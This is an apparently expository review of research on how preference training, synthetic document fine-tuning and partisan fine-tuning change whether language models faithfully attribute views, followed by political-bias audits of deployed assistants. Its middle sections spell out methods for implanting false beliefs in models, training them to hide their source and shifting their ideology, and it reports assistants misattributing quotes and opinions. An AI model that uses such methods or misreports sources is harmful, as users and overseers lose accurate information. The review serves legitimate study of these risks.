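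score = [log P(summary given the document) − log P(summary alone)] / number of tokens

A high score means seeing the document makes the summary much more probable. Every checkpoint usually scored accurate summaries above inaccurate ones. On safety topics, this tendency weakened sharply at DPO and only partly recovered. On subjective topics, it ended up stronger than in the base model, so this training seems, if anything, to have improved how the model reports contested positions.

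They suggest that the gap widened because DPO's preference pairs often mark an accurate summary of an objectionable document as the worse answer. They caution that they haven't shown DPO itself to be at fault, since another training method might have widened the gap just as much with the same preferences. Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the preferences would require training matched models by several methods on identical data.

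### Taking the safety examples out

To see how much of the gap comes from safety training, Zahraei and colleagues trained models from the Llama-3.1 8B base model, using Tulu-3's data and methods. In one version, they left out the examples a classifier had marked as safety-related.

| Training | Gap: safety | Gap: facts and maths | Gap: subjective | Gap: all | Score on safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
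| Imitation, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 88.2 |
| Imitation, safety data removed | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 | 49.6 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 | 80.1 |
| DPO, safety data removed | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 48.4 |

With all the data, imitation alone produced 9.7 points of the final 21.8-point gap, so DPO contributed only a little more than half.

The researchers call safety data a primary driver of misreporting on safety topics, but removing it cut the gap on those topics by only 7.5 points, leaving about four fifths of it. Either the classifier missed many safety examples or most of the effect comes from elsewhere. The gap on facts and maths grew by 4.2 points, and the model's average score on the safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4, a large loss for an overall improvement of 1.6 points.

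### What the reward model prefers

An ordinary preference for true answers could explain some of what remains. Zahraei and colleagues used templates to write one accurate and one inaccurate response for each item in FaithConflict, in two formats, and scored them with Tulu-3's published reward model. The accurate response scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety topics, with an average margin about four times as large on subjective topics. For harmless factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, the accurate response scored higher in only 23.1% of pairs. A model trained to maximize these scores would learn to correct documents on topics where accurate responses score higher, even if it had never seen a safety example.

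The result for safety topics depends on how the inaccurate response is written. When the researchers compared summaries that models had produced, the accurate ones scored slightly lower on average, although the difference could have been chance. They suggest that the inaccurate summaries models write are often fluent, well-organised corrections, which the reward model scores highly, while the templated ones were crude. During DPO, the inaccurate summaries also scored higher on safety topics, while the accurate ones scored higher on subjective topics.

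DPO doesn't use a reward model, so this is indirect evidence about the preference data used in DPO, but it suggests that the data favors accurate reports of contested positions quite strongly.

### Rebuilding the preference pairs

The most direct remedy is to change which answer wins. Zahraei and colleagues took the Tulu-3 8B checkpoint from before DPO and ran DPO on 1,119 new pairs. In each one, the better answer was an accurate summary of an opposing document and the worse answer was an inaccurate one. They report that this cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points compared with the standard DPO model. Their other results make it possible to add the checkpoint that both versions started from:

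| Tulu-3 8B, no system prompt | Confirming documents (%) | Opposing documents (%) | Gap (points) | Opposing safety documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 94.7 | 88.4 | 6.3 | 86.0 |
| After standard DPO | 95.7 | 74.1 | 21.6 | 55.2 |
| After DPO on rebuilt pairs | 97.4 | 86.7 | 10.7 | 85.0 |

After DPO on the rebuilt pairs, the model's accuracy on opposing safety documents was 30 points higher than after standard DPO, but no higher than before DPO, even though every rebuilt pair rewarded accurate reporting of such documents. The rebuilt pairs may therefore have avoided the damage of the standard ones without teaching the model to report more accurately. Training on 1,119 ordinary pairs would have been a useful control, since a small run may do less damage whatever the pairs contain.

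The researchers also note that they didn't test the retrained model's safety or general ability. Preference training is partly meant to make models safer, so a developer would need to know how much of that safety the model lost when it was retrained on the new pairs.

### Implanting a claim with documents that assume it

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model further on generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked whether a model trained this way holds the claim or just repeats it. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and implanted 24 false claims, one at a time:

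1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model planned and wrote varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, then criticised and revised them.
3. They mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text.

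The web pages and a short marker at the start of each synthetic document kept the model from bringing up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

The belief-depth tests checked whether the model used the claim when nobody had mentioned it. For the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The safety rules and maintenance budget are relevant because hotter ovens are more dangerous and wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

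They then challenged the claim in three ways. They told the model that its training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim. Finally, they had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns.

For comparison, the researchers also tested the original model with the most convincing of 20 system prompts, and models altered by a method that edits individual associations. The edited models did badly throughout. The prompted models used the claims in tasks about as readily as the fine-tuned ones, but often gave them up when challenged. A test that only checked whether a model used the claim would not have revealed this difference. Probes also distinguished the prompted claims from the model's genuine knowledge.

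How well fine-tuning worked depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of claim | Example | After synthetic document fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held, though the original model often found such claims plausible too |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held under challenge |
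| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held under challenge |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used in some tasks, but brittle |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Claims of this kind also remained distinguishable from genuine knowledge inside the model. In a separate test of six claims from the last three rows of the table, Qwen 3 32B kept the implanted beliefs even when it reasoned for longer before answering.

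Training on varied documents had broader effects than training on paraphrases of one description. A model might therefore absorb more from hundreds of explanations of different essays supporting compulsory voting than from one explanation reworded hundreds of times.

Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that when training texts conflict, models favour claims that appear more often or come from sources that look trustworthy. If so, attributing a claim to a respected scholar might do little to stop a model from adopting it.

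Synthetic documents are also designed to make their claims look true. The writer of an attributed explanation claims only that someone holds the view, so the success of synthetic document fine-tuning doesn't show whether a model would adopt the view from such an explanation.

### Training a model to stop citing its source

Slocum and colleagues trained on standalone documents, whereas a model writing a summary has the source in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a set-up closer to summarising. Each training example opened with a false fact in a tagged field, followed by a document that treated the fact as true. They trained the model to produce the document but not the fact in the tag. They wanted a single model that would accept any new fact put in the field, without further training.

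Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. An answer that includes "the provided facts say" counts as a failure, even if it then uses the fact. Someone explaining an essay would normally be right to include that kind of attribution.

On simple questions about facts it hadn't trained on, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 other facts, and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model already went along with some of the facts, but it nearly always said where they had come from. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the supplied fact in 30% of answers, and in 8% it did so without citing the prompt. After training on 40 facts with 500 documents each, these shares rose to 57% and 32%. Training of this kind can therefore make a model omit an attribution it would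 otherwise have given.

The resulting beliefs were shallower than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. When a user twice said that reliable sources contradicted the fact, the model gave it up more often than models trained on that fact alone did.

Reinforcement learning then raised the belief rate further by rewarding the model only when it acted on the fact and never named its source, even in its written reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may have taught the model not to mention the source without making it believe the fact any more deeply. They had trained the model directly on their own measure of belief, so a higher score was weaker evidence that the model believed the fact.

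They also examined the model with a Jacobian lens, which shows which words the middle-layer activations make more likely. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" became prominent, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for true facts. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally representing the fact as false, though training may instead have changed how it represents falsehood in a way the lens missed.

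The learning rate sets how far each step of training changes the model. At the rate the researchers chose, the false facts affected the model's answers only when they were in the tag. At two higher rates, it also asserted them without the tag. Similarly, a model trained to summarise an essay by writing "Voting should be compulsory" might learn to say so only when the essay is there, or might come to say it anywhere. Which happens may depend on ordinary training settings as well as on the wording of the target.

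### Changing what a model says about someone else's view

Training can also change which positions a model attributes to other people. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, collected 2,178 documented positions held by 261 American public figures, then tried to make models attribute the opposite positions to them. The issues are contested, but what these figures have said about them is a matter of record.

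They tested eight methods, including DPO and techniques that alter a single layer, on two small open models. Answers scored 0 if they didn't give the new position, 1 if they gave it without consistent evidence, and 2 if they gave it with consistent evidence. They also insisted on the real position in follow-up questions, and checked whether the models now gave different positions for other politicians.

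The edits were often superficial. One edited model generated the claim that Kamala Harris supported an absolute right to gun ownership, then a description of her support for a ban on assault weapons. Another generated only the new position. But when prompted for evidence, edited models could invent some that fit the new position. Cao and colleagues then developed a training method that made models invent such evidence unprompted.

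To teach a model to explain an essay, a training example needs to include the author's reasons as well as her conclusion. If it gives only the conclusion, the model is left to supply reasons from whatever it already associates with her or the topic, instead of learning to report the ones she gave.

### Partisan answers as training targets

By 2022, researchers had already fine-tuned language models to reflect the ideologies of online communities. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested whether partisan answers on one topic would also shift a model's views on others. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 political questions on six topics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. The answers avoided party labels, so they read as ordinary own-voice text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on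 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from one topic, all leaning the same way, and had GPT-4 classify the models' later answers:

bias = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers

If 70% of a model's answers lean left and 10% lean right, its bias is −0.6. If training reverses those shares, its bias becomes +0.6, a shift of 1.2 out of a possible 2.

Both models moved toward the views they were trained on, and the effect spread to other topics. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly to the right on science, even though the researchers had removed training questions that touched on the other topics. Training on as few as 100 pairs could shift a model, and so could a dataset in which only 2% of the examples were partisan.

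The persona selection view described earlier could explain this spread. An assistant that gives conservative answers about race is probably a conservative, so training that makes those answers likely also makes conservative answers about science likely. The model may instead have learned a writing style that GPT-4 labels as partisan. Human graders and other models largely agreed with GPT-4's labels, but they could have been responding to the same style.

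Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, followed this up with a study of five positions, from progressive left to conservative right. They replaced the generated answers with statements by real politicians, and trained models to complete party manifestos, rank political statements and analyse bills before Congress. Their tests included voting on bills, a task that is harder to pass by copying a style. Fine-tuning made the three models much better at expressing and distinguishing the five positions, while naming the desired ideology in the prompt added little.

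Neither study challenged the models as Slocum and colleagues did, so the shifts may have been shallow. A model trained to vote like a conservative could be playing a role, like the historical personas that gave up their period's mistaken beliefs when questioned. Both studies also used models that are now several generations old.

### From implanted facts to adopted values

The evidence on misreporting covers contested positions, at least when they are stated as one-sentence conclusions. The FaithGap stayed near zero on subjective topics throughout training, and the reward model strongly preferred accurate reports. Training seems to cause misreporting on disputed facts instead.

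The evidence that training can implant a view is harder to apply to contested positions. The belief-depth tests show that training can implant some factual claims deeply, and the partisan studies show that it can shift stated political views. That training can implant a contested position as deeply as a plausible false fact is still an inference from combining the two.

Training might be able to implant a view such as "Voting should be compulsory", since implanted claims were most brittle when they contradicted things the model knew well, and no settled fact contradicts this one. But models may also have learned to treat political questions even-handedly, which could make a one-sided view hard to implant, as knowledge of basic physics did with the inverse cube law. The voting essay also contains factual claims, such as "Compulsory voting raises turnout". This one is plausible, so documents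 that presuppose it could probably implant it. A model might then favour the law more because it believed the premise, without having learned anything new about what the state may demand of its citizens.

The belief-depth tests would need some changes to measure this. A tester could still argue against the position for four turns, or ask the model to draft a town council's plan for dealing with low turnout and see whether it proposes compulsory voting. Asking the model to estimate a quantity would test whether it accepts the claim about turnout, but not whether it accepts the conclusion. We would also learn less from asking it to criticise an essay than we do when testing beliefs about facts, because people can find faults in an argument for a law they support.

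### Three targets for the voting essay

Suppose the developer wants to train a model to respond to the voting essay when a user asks for an explanation. Three of the sample explanations given earlier could serve as targets:

- Own voice: "Voting should be compulsory", followed by the author's reasons and doubts with no attribution.
- Attributed reconstruction: "The author argues that voting should be compulsory", followed by her reasons, how they support the conclusion, and how sure she is of each.
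- Attributed reconstruction with a separate assessment: the same reconstruction, followed by a marked judgement such as "Assessment, not part of the author's case: the jury comparison needs more than high turnout. If many reluctant voters choose at random, a larger electorate may not make the result any more representative of what the public wants."

The experiments support some expectations about these targets, but none of them compared the three.

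| Target | What it rewards | What researchers have tested | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own voice | Asserting the author's claims when her essay is in the prompt | Own-voice documents can implant factual claims; partisan answers can shift stated views; training can make a model stop citing the prompt | Own-voice summaries of essays would have the same effects |
| Attributed reconstruction | Connecting each claim with its author, her reasons and her confidence | DPO on pairs that favoured accurate reports left a smaller FaithGap than standard DPO | Attribution keeps the model from adopting the view |
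| Reconstruction with assessment | Reporting the view unchanged and judging it separately | In one model, an instruction that ruled out disclaimers led to more altered reports | Training on separate assessments would reduce overrides |

The attributed reconstruction looks like the best default for explaining an essay, but a model could meet much of this target by learning to begin with "The author argues". In preference training, what else the model learns depends on the worse answer in each pair. If that answer states the essay's claims in the model's own voice, the model may learn only to add an attribution. A better pair would contrast the reconstruction with another attributed answer that says the author "shows" what she only suspects, or that omits the connection between turnout and the jury comparison. Some pairs should use essays with altered premises, so that the model can't succeed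 by recalling the usual arguments.

The developer should use the same format for essays on both sides. If the examples attribute arguments against compulsory voting but state arguments for it in the model's own voice, they teach a view through their format. Including marked assessments only after essays on one side would have a similar effect.

The assessment also brings back the risk that attribution was meant to reduce, because it is written in the model's own voice. If the developer's staff write thousands of assessments and most of them find fault with compulsory voting, the model may learn to oppose it. The partisan studies suggest that fairly few examples could be enough. If the staff assess only how well the reasons support the conclusion, their politics should have less influence, though their choice of which weaknesses to mention can still favour one side. The developer could instead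 have the model write the assessments before training and use them as training targets, which would mostly preserve whatever leaning the model already had.

An experiment could test whether attribution makes a difference. A researcher would train three copies of a model on explanations of the same few hundred essays in favour of compulsory voting, using a different target for each copy. A fourth copy would train on explanations of essays about something else. As many assessments would defend the authors' reasoning as criticise it, to avoid adding another view to the training data.

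The researcher would then ask each copy about compulsory voting in a new conversation, without an essay, and follow up with challenges and the town council task. If only the own-voice copy now favoured the law, attribution would have protected the others from the shift. If all three had moved by the same amount, reading the arguments during training would be enough to shift a model, even if its explanations carefully named the author. Finally, the researcher would ask each copy to explain new essays against compulsory voting, to check whether any protection had made its reports less accurate.

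## Audits of deployed assistants on contested subjects

Most people use language models through finished products, asking questions such as why conservatives oppose immigration or whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. An audit involves asking a product many such questions and grading the answers. Audits cover far more topics than the experiments described so far, but graders see only the product's written answers, so they can count how often an assistant states a political opinion in its own voice but not how often it holds one.

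### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviour the company wants from Claude on its own platforms. Claude should avoid giving unsolicited political opinions and prefer neutral words to politically loaded ones. It should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would accept, which is the standard of the ideological Turing test. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow these rules.

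The rules seem written more for questions than for texts that a user supplies, and two of them could make an explanation less faithful to its source. If the voting essay's author had called non-voters "freeloaders", a neutral word would make her sound milder than she is. Adding the case against compulsory voting would also misreport her, unless the explanation marks it as someone else's view. The best-case rule fits the attributed reconstruction better, although the best case for compulsory voting may not be the one she made.

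Anthropic also writes descriptions of character traits and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that match them. One trait describes a model that tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Another describes a model that is generally happy to offer opinions but gives information without taking sides on subjects such as abortion and gun control. The second trait describes withholding an opinion, which is different from not having one. If this training works perfectly, an auditor will learn nothing about the model's leanings from its answers.

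OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains the Model Spec principle "Seeking the Truth Together" as keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. OpenAI then built a test based on this principle.

### Opinions stated as the model's own

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, mostly from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral prompt on border policy is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative prompt is a claim that the country is being invaded, followed by a question about why the military isn't involved.

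GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own instead of as other people's views;
- covering one side more than another, when the user hadn't asked for a one-sided explanation;
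- refusing a political question without good reason.

The third fault, which OpenAI calls "personal political expression", comes closest to measuring endorsement, but it mostly measures attribution. "Voting should be compulsory" would probably count against a model, but "Supporters argue that voting should be compulsory" would not. The same model could write both, and a developer could lower the score by teaching it to add "supporters argue". A summary of the voting essay without such attribution might also count against the model, even if the user wanted only four lines and knew whose views they were.

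OpenAI reports that personal opinion was one of the three most common forms of bias, along with one-sided coverage and amplifying the user's stance. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score 0 either, so a low score doesn't measure how much opinion is left in the model.

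OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code. If 1 response in 100 concerned politics, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of the political responses. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare.

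Edwards (2025) argued in the Ars Technica article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that the details of OpenAI's evaluation don't match the company's talk of objectivity. Two of the five faults do concern how the model treats the user, and a model could avoid both while leaning heavily to one side. The evaluation also left out answers that rely on web search, which many people would use when following a current dispute with an assistant.

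### Paired requests from opposing sides

Anthropic's evaluation asks for the same kind of help from two opposing political perspectives. For compulsory voting, one prompt might request a persuasive essay in favour and the other a persuasive essay against. The full set has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and 9 types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness: whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
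- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

These are the results in percentages. The "below" figures follow from Anthropic's statements about which models scored highest.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | below 31 | below 9 |
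| Grok 4 | 96 | 34 | near 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 46 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 35 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | below 31 | below 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 31 | 9 |

Even-handedness has an advantage over the FaithGap because imbalances in opposite directions can't cancel: a pair lowers the score whether it favours the left or the right. But the score is an average, so it can still hide a problem concentrated in a few topics. A model could score 94% while treating one side worse in every pair on 9 of the 150 topics.

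A "however" raises the score on the second measure, though it could be a fault in an explanation. Zahraei and colleagues counted a correction appended to a summary as unfaithful to the source. Both choices make sense for their own task, since someone who asks whether voting should be compulsory may want to hear the other side, but someone who asks what an essay says needs to know which sentences come from its author.

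The comparison between companies is also uneven. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its app, which tells the model to follow the rules on political topics described above. Grok and Llama were tested with their own published system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini with none. Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect its lack of one, although Gemini scored highest without one. All six models now have successors.

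### Who grades, and by what standard

Both companies built their own tests, used their own models as graders, and had reasons to want good results. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI".

Anthropic responds to the worry about self-grading by reporting that other graders gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions so others could repeat the test. OpenAI says it used its reference answers to check its grader. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

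Agreement between graders makes deliberate favouritism less likely, but models trained on similar text may miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also shows that the graders sometimes applied the instructions differently. On a sample of 250 prompts, the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, whereas Claude failed the pair because that answer did not engage with the request.

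Ordinary users may judge differently from either grader. Harrison (2025), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. The perception is harder to dismiss as partisan suspicion because Democrats shared it, but it is still evidence about how the answers read. Many of the models could be prompted to answer in a more neutral style, which more users trusted.

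A deeper objection is that nobody has established what a neutral answer would be. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, point out that bias normally means deviation from a true value. They argue that political bias can't be well defined because political neutrality isn't. They prefer to describe the pattern of positions a model expresses, as political scientists do with legislators.

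Equal treatment is one possible standard of neutrality, but people disagree about when it is fair. Suppose one user asks for evidence that compulsory voting raises turnout and another asks for evidence that it doesn't. If most studies find that it does, an assistant has to give the second user weaker evidence or make the two cases look closer than they are. Anthropic's rules partly address this by calling for accuracy on every topic and for multiple perspectives only where consensus is lacking. But its grader checks for evidence of similar strength on both sides. People also often disagree about whether a question is still open. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

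### What journalists found in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran another large audit with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The organisers then removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers.

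They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Three other measures bear more directly on whether an assistant keeps other people's views separate from its own text. These are the percentages of answers with significant problems:

| Assistant | Opinion not kept apart from fact | Inaccurate direct quotes | Added editorial comment |
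|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Gemini | 6 | 20 | 11 |
| All four | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| All four, minor problems included | 24 | 40 | 20 |

The figures for quotes cover only the 1,053 answers that contained any, and the figures for editorial comment cover the 2,221 that drew on the broadcaster's content or claimed to. The last row comes from adding up the counts in the report's appendix. The last two rows differ greatly, so a reader's impression of these assistants will depend heavily on whether they think minor problems matter.

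The examples resemble errors that could appear in an explanation of the voting essay. When asked what NATO does, Copilot wrote that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. It took this claim from an interview with a Czech politician but did not attribute it to the politician. Gemini made the opposite mistake with Sweden's public broadcaster, SVT, which had reported on criticism of Orbán, by naming SVT as one of the critics.

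Perplexity altered a union leader's words about a strike in Birmingham. She had said that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions". ChatGPT described Donald Trump's methods for setting tariffs as "simplistic" and "even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word.

Copilot may have produced the NATO sentence by dropping the words "he said" while shortening an interview, rather than by endorsing NATO. A paired design like FaithConflict could help distinguish these explanations. Auditors would give the assistant one interview with a supporter of NATO and another with a critic, and count how often each opinion loses its attribution. Equal rates would suggest carelessness in shortening the text. If the assistant stated only the supporter's claims as fact, that would be some evidence of a leaning.

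The set-up may also have caused some of the misattributions. The prompts requested a broadcaster's sources, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its reporting. Phrases such as "according to Radio France", with no link to support them, appeared in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

Journalists know their own reporting well, but they work for organisations that compete with these assistants for readers, and they may not all have applied the scale the same way. Depending on the broadcaster, 1% to 17% of answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact. Language and the available sources could explain part of that range, and the EBU accepts that differences in how journalists rated answers probably contributed.

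The BBC had run a smaller study six months earlier, and its results for this problem fell from 12% to 3% between the rounds. The two rounds used different questions and partly different versions of the products, which may explain some of the fall. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures. A Polish research body has repeated the study in the meantime, and Markowska (2026) reports similar results in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*.

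Assistants can also invent a contested position. The journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots for the day's main Quebec news every day for a month. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, ChatGPT wrote that one incident had reignited a debate about rural road safety. The article it was summarising did not mention such a debate, and Roy did not know of one.

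### Separating the politician's stance from the model's

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, ask models to report a view and then give their own, which none of these audits does. Their benchmark, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, half from ruling groups and half from the opposition.

For each post, the model first describes the politician's stance in one field, then gives its own in a second. Five of the prompts offer a choice between support, opposition, neutrality and uncertainty. Two others tell the model that it is a social media bot and ask it to write a reply or a comment, which must express a clear opinion and not just summarize. Another model, Gemma-3-27B, classifies these responses.

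For a post in favour of compulsory voting, the first field should restate the post's position, with something like "The politician wants the law to require people to vote", and the second should give the model's own stance, either "I support the statement" or "I oppose the statement". This separates restatement from agreement more clearly than inferring agreement from a summary. But the published results on political stance use only the second field, so a model that misread a post could appear to disagree with it. Two annotators examined 30 cases in which the methods gave conflicting stances, making 90 assessments in all. In 10 of these assessments the model had responded to a side issue, and in 9 its response was that it lacked the context to judge.

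The stances also depended on how Osman and colleagues asked. In 2,000 cases from Gemma-3-12B, the multiple-choice answers, the reply and the comment agreed in only 714. The main results count a stance only when it was consistent across methods. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 42 of 100 posts from the Russian opposition and opposed 2. It supported 4 of 100 posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17. Most models favoured posts by US Democrats over those by Republicans. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any group, which looks more like a tendency to agree than a set of political views.

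Most of the models were small open ones rather than the products people use, and users don't usually tell an assistant to behave like a social media bot. The instruction helps, though, because it gets around the models' tendency to withhold opinions, which seems to come partly from fine-tuning. When Osman and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. They suggest that developers may have been encouraging neutrality. An audit that counted only volunteered opinions would record this as an improvement, even if the models' leanings hadn't changed.

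Even a stance that a model repeats reliably may come from the role it has been given. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote as members of Congress, rule as Supreme Court justices and answer surveys as voters. They call the results "role-conditioned ideological patterns" and say these aren't claims about beliefs. The findings were broadly similar, though, when they left the roles out. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others.

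They also tested whether these positions influence people. In a randomised experiment, US voters discussed a policy issue with a model. When the researchers had told the model to argue for one side, voters moved more than 10 percentage points further towards that side than voters whose model had no such instructions. Uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.
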